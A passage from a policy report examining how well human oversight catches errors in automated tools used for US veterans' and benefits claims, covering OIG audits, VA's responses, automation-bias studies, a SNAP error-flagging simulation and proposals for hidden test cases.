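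The evidence supports Green's remedy better than the general claim behind it. Human oversight worked well in one child-protection agency and badly in the chatbot trial, so an agency cannot tell from a policy document whether oversight will work.

### Rejecting advice is not the same as catching errors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of oversight, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

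The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed both kinds of AI equally often. Those without AI tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI favoured men.

Yet these participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, since their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed. Despite these frequent rejections, the discriminatory part of the advice still influenced them. Auditors should therefore be wary when an agency cites frequent overrides as proof of good oversight.

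People may also reject advice for the wrong reasons. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2023 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, as evidence of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes. Their own results only partly support this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices, but no more with AI than without it.

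The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which VA's raters had.

### A simulation of AI flags for payment errors

Software can also look for officials' mistakes. From October 2027, US states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, published in November 2026, Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways for a state to check cases before it pays. Reviewers could start with the cases a statistical model rates as risky, check specific discrepancies that a language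 model flags, or combine the two.

No such flagging tool was used. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a case file, that 80 per cent of its flags would be real errors, and that reviewers would correct 80 per cent of the real errors they checked. On these assumptions, 100 flags would include 80 real errors and lead to 64 corrections, but nobody has yet observed this result in an office.

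The simulation used federal data for fiscal year 2024 and started with 27 jurisdictions at or above 6 per cent. The combined method brought 26 of them below the threshold, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically took reviewers about seven times as long. AI flags alone did badly in states such as Massachusetts because a language model cannot find income that an applicant never mentioned.

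Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Brought below 6% by AI flags alone | By flags and risk scores together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Tool flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| Tool flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all real flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
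| Tool can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| Tool can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

The combined method holds up well in these tests, but Chohlas-Wood did not vary the share of flags that are real. The simulation also in effect sets the wrong-change rate to zero, because reviewers lose time on false flags but never change a correct payment because of one. If reviewers acted on 5 of the 20 false flags in every 100, they would create 5 new errors and the net gain would fall from 64 to 59. That would not overturn the result, but a less accurate tool with more trusting reviewers might.

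The cost advantage is also less certain than the number of states. The simulation allows 5 minutes to check a flag and 10 minutes to check each category of information, such as earned income, without a flag. Allowing only 5 minutes per category reduced the cost ratio from about 7 to 3.5. Chohlas-Wood cites a real state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes per case, or less than 2.5 minutes per category. If the ratio kept falling in proportion, it would drop below 2, although such quick checks may also miss more. States should time their own reviewers before budgeting for a sevenfold saving.

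### From the laboratory to an office with quotas

The VA and Home Office tools mainly summarise long files, but none of the experiments tested this use, so they didn't measure whether officials would notice that a summary had left out a hospital stay or a period in detention. An omission is probably harder to catch than a wrong answer to a question.

Other differences between a trial and an office could make officials more or less likely to catch errors in the office. Adjudicators there can open the file and the manual, which should raise the catch rate. They also have to justify decisions that someone may appeal, and earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their choices. The same body of research links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on a tool. Neither the Los Angeles caseworkers nor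 the Colorado adjudicators had a production quota during the trials, whereas VA's raters can lose their jobs for missing theirs. Officials with a legal duty to consider all the evidence may still lack the time to read it.

Professional training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI, but warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. Job experience may not have the same effect as training, since years of experience made little difference to accuracy in the chatbot trial.

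Office staff can also stop using a tool, which trial participants usually cannot do. The Los Angeles chatbot went through a 14-week live pilot as well, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* notes that use tended to decline. A trial that puts a suggestion next to every question may therefore exaggerate both how much the tool would help staff in practice and how much it would harm them.

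Applying the 18.5 per cent catch rate to VA or the Home Office would therefore be a mistake. But the trials do justify putting the burden of proof on an agency that says its officials will catch the tool's mistakes.

### Hidden test cases

An agency could measure how often its adjudicators catch the tool's errors by mixing test cases with known answers into their ordinary work. It would take closed claims, have several experts agree on the right result for each, and change the names and other identifying details. Some test cases would come with a faulty output from the tool and the rest with a correct one, so that the agency could also measure how often adjudicators wrongly change correct outputs.

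The best errors to plant are ones the tool has actually made, such as omitting a blood pressure reading from a summary sheet, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. To address this, Gosciak and colleagues took their wrong suggestions from language models' actual answers.

If adjudicators caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish an effective safeguard from a nominal one. The rate at which reviewers wrongly change correct outputs is harder to estimate. With this catch rate and the 5 per cent error rate in the earlier example, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers wrongly change more than about 3.2 per cent of correct outputs. An agency would need some 2,300 correct test cases to distinguish 3.2 per cent from 4. It would do better to estimate this rate from real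 claims, where correct outputs are plentiful. Both estimates would be less precise if a few adjudicators handled most of the cases, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

Test cases have to be rare, or adjudicators will become unusually alert. If an agency mixed 500 test cases, 100 of them with errors, into 10,000 real claims, the proportion of wrong outputs adjudicators see would rise only from 5 per cent to just under 6.

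Test cases also have to be convincing. A VA rater can look up a veteran in several systems, so a fictional veteran needs a consistent record in all of them. An asylum decision maker who doubts a summary may want to question the applicant again, but a test case has no real applicant.

Agencies should not plant errors in live claims, because a missed error could lead to someone losing a pension or being deported. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged that a randomised field trial giving child-protection staff faulty scores would not be ethically feasible. Agencies can avoid the danger by using closed claims, if the software blocks any payment, letter or examination order that a test case would trigger. Closed claims still contain medical histories or accounts of torture, so the agency needs a lawful basis for reusing them and strict limits on who sees them.

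The tests also make real claimants wait longer. If each claim took two hours, 500 test cases would use 1,000 hours, about half a year of one adjudicator's work. The agency should count test cases towards quotas, since otherwise it would penalise staff for taking part. It should also tell staff that the tests exist, but not which cases are tests. It should promise not to discipline anyone over the results, because adjudicators who feared punishment would put their effort into spotting the tests.

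A cheaper method is to study faults that have already happened, as researchers did in Allegheny County. When an agency discovers that a tool gave wrong results, it can list the affected claims and count how many of the errors officials noticed. For the payment calculator that VA disabled in 2024, this review would measure how often officials caught errors under real quotas and deadlines, and identify the veterans whom VA had underpaid.

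## What agencies do after an audit

An inspector general can recommend that an agency repair a tool or review the claims it affected, but the agency decides whether to do so. Before publishing, the auditors send a draft to the agency's managers, who can correct facts and must say whether they concur with each recommendation. If VA managers concur, they must submit a plan and set their own completion date, as VA OIG (2019) explained in testimony to Congress. The auditors then judge whether the plan meets the intent of the recommendation.

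An agency that concurs with a recommendation accepts it. VA concurs in part when it accepts some of a recommendation and disputes the rest. In 2023, for example, it agreed to check the blood pressure summary sheets but would not tie those checks to the accuracy of raters' decisions. VA concurs in principle when it agrees with the aim but does not fully accept the remedy. It gave this answer in 2023 to a recommendation for better figures on processing times, adding that it would rather not spend its limited resources on new measures for so few claims.

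VA can also reject an audit recommendation. In an older audit of automated burial payments, VA OIG recommended that VA enforce its requirement for proof of death before the software released a payment. VA rejected that recommendation and accepted the other four.

An inspector general can keep a recommendation open, report to Congress and audit the programme again. It cannot order VA to rewrite a rule, switch off a calculator, pay a survivor what VA owes, discipline a manager or meet the dates VA sets. Congress has stronger powers because it can change the law or the budget.

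### Where VA's recommendations stand

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General lists each recommendation on its website as open, closed and implemented, or closed and not implemented, so VA has not necessarily done what a closed recommendation asked. For example, an old recommendation asked VA to stabilise the requirements for its main claims system and fix the system's performance problems, and the office lists it as not implemented.

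| Audit | What the OIG recommended | VA's answer | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, 2023 | Make the summary sheets more accurate and complete | Concurred | Closed December 2025 |
| | Give all claims processors clear, consistent guidance | Concurred | Closed November 2024 |
| | Improve checks on the sheets and final decisions | Concurred in part | Closed September 2025 |
| | Compare processing times with and without the tool | Concurred in principle | Closed December 2025 |
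| Survivors' claims, April 2026 | Make automated decisions and letters follow the law and the manual | Concurred in part | Open in August 2026; due October 2026 |
| | Revise the quality checklist | Concurred | Closed July 2026 |
| | Ask VA's lawyers whether the plan sent to Congress complied with the PACT Act | Concurred in principle | Closed July 2026 |
| Overrides, May 2026 | Explain what a valid justification contains | Concurred | Open in May 2026; due July 2026 |
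| | Bring back override reviews, with feedback to each rater | Concurred | Open in May 2026; due December 2026 |
| | Monitor whether the reviews work | Concurred | Open in May 2026; due March 2027 |
| | Decide whether VA needs the override review tab | Concurred | Open in May 2026; due January 2027 |
| | Fix the limitations of the managers' dashboard | Concurred | Open in May 2026; due December 2026 |

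### The prototype defence and the closure of the 2023 audit

VA's main defence against the 2023 audit was that the auditors had looked too early. Terrence Hayes, then its press secretary, told Fox News that the claims dated from the prototype stage and that VA had "dramatically improved" the process since. VA had indeed limited the pilot to a few raters and one kind of claim, but the raters were deciding real claims.

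VA had also changed the purpose of the summary sheet. According to its formal response to the VA Office of Inspector General, it first wanted a sheet containing all the data a rater would need. When it found that the software could not produce one, it redefined the sheet as an aid for finding as much of the evidence as the software could locate. This change was realistic, but the sheet then had a much lower standard to meet. Now that VA expects omissions, it needs to limit how many it will accept, which its targets for reading text correctly do not do.

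In August 2023, before the OIG published the audit, VA asked it to close all four recommendations. VA cited its new testing plan and a survey answered by 78 of 142 raters. It also cited an assessment by MITRE, an outside contractor, which found that VA's quality controls followed current best practice. VA's published response contained no new error rate for the sheets. The OIG left all four recommendations open.

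The last two recommendations did not close until December 2025. The status page of the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) gives the dates but not the evidence for closing them. The best evidence would have been a new random sample of sheets checked against the claims files. But the OIG had asked VA only to improve the technology and "demonstrate progress", so it could have accepted something weaker, such as a record of software changes.

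The closure of the recommendation on quality checks is the most puzzling, because VA had refused half of it. Either VA later began checking decisions raters made with the tool, or the OIG accepted less than it had asked for.

VA's figures on speed also needed more work than it had suggested. In June 2023 it reported that blood pressure claims took an average of 122.7 days with the tool and 168.9 without, a saving of 27 per cent. Its January figures had implied a saving of 59 per cent. The two comparisons cover different mixes of claims, and neither shows how much of the saving came from the tool rather than the choice of claims. MITRE's estimate of 45 days saved per claim is close to the June difference, but if it came from the same comparison, it has the same weakness.

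The War Horse reported in 2026 that the watchdog had signed off on VA's progress. The report was accurate but easy to read too broadly, because the two recommendations on accuracy named only the blood pressure sheet, and by then the tool covered many other conditions.

### Survivors' claims and the new platform

In response to the main recommendation on survivors' claims, VA said it planned to launch a new system, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026 and make the repairs after the move, by 31 October. If VA kept to this schedule, the new system could have issued the same defective letters for up to six months.

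VA gave the VA Office of Inspector General a list of repairs that would improve the explanation and the code sheet, add the dates on which VA received evidence, and deal with favourable findings. VA did not specifically mention the faults that led to improper payments, such as the one that let the software grant a claim for pulmonary hypertension without a medical opinion. However, VA said its written requirements addressed the auditors' concerns, so those requirements may cover these faults.

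Moving to a new platform can also introduce errors, as may have happened when VA's special monthly compensation calculator was converted. VA could look for such errors by running a set of past claims through both pension systems.

On 8 July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed the recommendation on the quality checklist, but the recommendation to repair the automation was still open in late August. An agency can easily produce a new checklist as evidence. To learn whether the checklist works, the auditors would need to see what reviewers find with it, preferably on some letters with known defects.

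### The rule VA removed in March 2025

In March 2025 the auditors told VA that the software was not producing the long explanations VA's manual required. VA deleted the requirement that month, for both automated and manual decisions on survivors' benefits.

This may have been a sensible simplification. Employees were already using the short form in many decisions, and a survivor whose claim has succeeded may not need several paragraphs explaining why. The auditors agreed that a short explanation would often be enough. VA also changed the rule for both employees and software, so the software's standard was no lower.

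The less favourable reading is that VA lowered the standard to fit the tool. The timing supports this, since VA acted within weeks of hearing that almost every automated decision broke the rule. The manual still required staff to add text when a decision needed more explanation, for example when the evidence for and against a claim was equally persuasive. An employee can recognise such a case, but the OIG found that the software could not, so a short form that suits most claims may leave the difficult ones unexplained.

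The old rule probably required too much in simple cases, but VA removed it without giving the software a way to identify the harder ones. VA could have had the software send claims with conflicting medical evidence to an employee, as it already did with claims it could not grant.

The change also affects how to interpret later audits. In the OIG's sample, 159 of 160 decisions lacked the long explanation. Under the new manual, those 159 would pass on this point without any change to what survivors received. Auditors who compare error rates before and after March 2025 should apply one version of the rule to both periods. VA could not remove the more serious defects by changing its manual, because federal law requires it to summarise the evidence and identify favourable findings.

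### What VA told Congress

VA sent Congress its modernisation plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. The OIG found that VA did not disclose in either document that software was granting some survivors' claims from start to finish, or explain how it was applying the PACT Act's principles to those claims.

VA concurred in principle with the recommendation to ask its lawyers about the plan. It said it agreed with the aim of communicating effectively with Congress, had consulted the lawyers again and was considering its next steps. It also pointed out that it had paid some survivors automatically since 2014 under a process that Congress had written into law.

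That history helps VA only a little. The older process pays survivors of veterans who were rated totally disabled, without a formal claim. For the newer grants, the software has to connect the cause of death with the veteran's service, which is harder and more error-prone. A member of Congress could have known about the older payments but not the newer ones.

VA's account also dates the start of the newer automation to November 2019, but staff had told the auditors that VA began phasing in the automation in May 2020. If the earlier date is right, the analyst who reported missing evidence in April 2020 may have been looking at decisions about real survivors rather than tests.

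The OIG closed this recommendation in July 2026. The OIG had asked VA to consult its lawyers and take corrective action "if needed", so VA could comply without amending the plan. The OIG's status page does not give the lawyers' advice or show whether VA corrected anything. Congress has learned of the practice anyway, because the OIG sends its reports to the veterans' committees.

### Plans for overrides

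VA concurred with all five recommendations on overrides. Its deadlines sensibly put the guidance first, because reviewers cannot fairly criticise a justification until VA has told raters what it should contain. The reviews follow in December 2026, and a plan to check whether they work is due three months later.

The new dashboard is due by 31 December 2026. VA told its Office of Inspector General that the dashboard would have more accurate data, real-time national figures and a better display. VA began developing it in February, and the auditors had not tested it when they published their review in May. They could check whether it correctly shows some overrides that raters later reversed and some that reviewers had already examined, because the old dashboard showed neither kind correctly.

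Even a good dashboard will not show a rater that an override was wrong. VA concurred with a recommendation that included feedback to each rater, but its written response promised to restore the review process and did not mention that feedback. VA also withdrew its last set of review procedures after 13 months. A plan would therefore be weak evidence, and the OIG should see several months of completed reviews, and the feedback raters received, before closing the recommendation.

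VA has been slow to change the warnings themselves. In April 2025, staff asked for changes to the re-examination warning, which raters were usually wrong to dismiss. By December, VA had not made the changes and was reconsidering its options.

### GAO's count of recommendations

Thomas told Congress in July 2026 that GAO had made 43 recommendations on VA's disability compensation programme since 2021. VA had implemented 28 of them, or 65 per cent, and had taken some steps on the other 15.

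The count covers the whole programme, so it does not measure VA's oversight of decision-support tools. Five of the recommendations concern medical examinations by contractors, and ten concern training for claims processors. One recommendation, still open, is that VA recalculate the financial incentives it has paid examination contractors since 2022.

Some of this work is indirectly relevant to the tools. VA has not yet shown that it is carrying out its plans to evaluate claims processors' training, and a poorly trained rater is less likely to notice when a summary is wrong. But VA could implement all 43 recommendations without measuring how often raters miss these errors.

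### Who is responsible when a decision is wrong

The audited cases involve five parties, each of which controls something different and can plausibly blame another.

| Party | Should answer for | Could blame |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Missing evidence that a reasonable search would have found | The tool's owner, for a bad summary or bad guidance; managers, for the quota |
| Tool's owner | The rules, the decision to release the tool, and the response to error reports | The official, who must check everything; the vendor |
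| Vendor | Software that does not perform as the contract requires | The agency, which chose the targets and controls the data |
| Quality team | Errors it should have caught with the checks it was given | Whoever wrote the checklist or dismissed its findings |
| Agency head | Deadlines, staffing, and disputes between offices | The offices that did not report the problem |

The dispute over single blood pressure readings shows how each party to a decision can hold another responsible for it. The automation office told raters that one reading could be enough, and VA later said that the Compensation Service had approved this in February 2022. When asked in November 2022, VA's lawyers saw little legal risk, partly because raters had to review all the evidence "meticulously" whatever the summary sheet contained. Raters could therefore point to the automation office, the office could point to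 the Compensation Service and the lawyers, and the lawyers were relying on the raters.

The Compensation Service could point out in reply that the automation and policy offices had gone to the lawyers without it, even though an agreement signed in February 2022 made it responsible for obtaining legal advice on such questions. When the auditors showed the automation office's leaders eight wrong decisions in November 2022, the leaders said they would have to find out whether the automation or the raters had caused the errors.

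In this case, the offices that issued and approved the guidance bear most of the responsibility, because raters who followed it were doing what VA told them to do. The rater who missed the third reading in the treatment records has less of an excuse, because that rater had a duty to search the file and the sheet carried a warning. But if many raters miss the same kind of omission, the tool's owner should stop treating the misses as individual lapses.

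Vendors are harder to judge because VA has published little about their performance. The War Horse reports that the summary tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. In 2023 VA tested whether its vendors interpreted samples of text correctly. A vendor could pass this test even if the sheet omitted readings held in a system the software could not search. VA also gave staff at its pilot offices "feedback trackers" for reporting faults. The automation office monitored these reports and passed them on to the vendor. If VA kept the dates, these records would show whether the office or the vendor caused a delay.

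The quality reviewers in the blood pressure pilot reported the deficiencies they noticed, but the automation office discounted those deficiencies, so the office should be accountable for the perfect score.

The Pension and Fiduciary Service is mainly responsible for the defective rule on survivors' claims. It wrote the rules and the quality checklist, and it dismissed the analyst's report. There is no rater to blame, and VA's technology office is not the main cause because its code correctly applied the rule.

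The OIG addresses its recommendations to the under secretary for benefits, who can settle disputes between these offices. That official should also make sure someone is responsible for every task. VA's 2022 charter for automated claims set a goal of faster processing but named no office to analyse whether the tool achieved it.

### One central system or thousands of officials

Supporters of automation can argue that a central system is easier to correct than a large workforce. VA can fix a software error once, and every later claim benefits. When thousands of raters misunderstand a rule, VA has to write guidance, train them and check that they follow it, and new recruits may make the same mistake. VA relied on a similar point when it told the OIG that its automated process had no "human variance" to check for.

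The OIG replied that a defect in a fixed rule will recur until someone repairs it. In its audit of burial benefits, for example, VA OIG (2025) estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 automated claims, or 83 per cent, contained an error, and that about 2,000 led to underpayments totalling $1.9 million. The software processed most burial and plot allowances correctly but mishandled the cost of transporting veterans' remains.

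MeriTalk described a case in which a surviving spouse ticked "no" for transport costs but sent a funeral bill that included $735 for them. The software paid the other allowances without passing the claim to an employee or telling the spouse about the discrepancy. It had no rules to ensure it handled these costs properly. An employee reading the bill might have noticed the mistake without a rule, which is a better argument for human review than repetition alone.

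Whether software makes fewer errors than officials depends largely on how fast the agency repairs faults. If officials decide 1,000 claims a month and get 5 per cent wrong, they make 600 errors a year. Software that gets 2 per cent wrong would make 240. If an update introduces a fault that causes another 100 errors a month, the software still makes fewer errors over the year as long as the agency repairs the fault within about three and a half months. VA took eight months to disable the faulty compensation calculator after the OIG notified it of the review. Survivors' decisions were still missing evidence more than five years after the analyst reported the problem.

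Software and people also differ less than either side suggests, because officials who follow the same bad guidance make the same mistake, as they did in the blood pressure pilot. If a few officials question the guidance, that provides some protection, but VA would still have to find and correct the decisions of those who did not.

Automation has a clear advantage after an audit, because an agency that keeps good records can list every claim a faulty rule affected and decide those claims again. VA could do this for the survivors' claims its software granted. But the OIG did not recommend it, so VA could implement all three of the OIG's recommendations without paying survivors what it already owed them or sending corrected letters.
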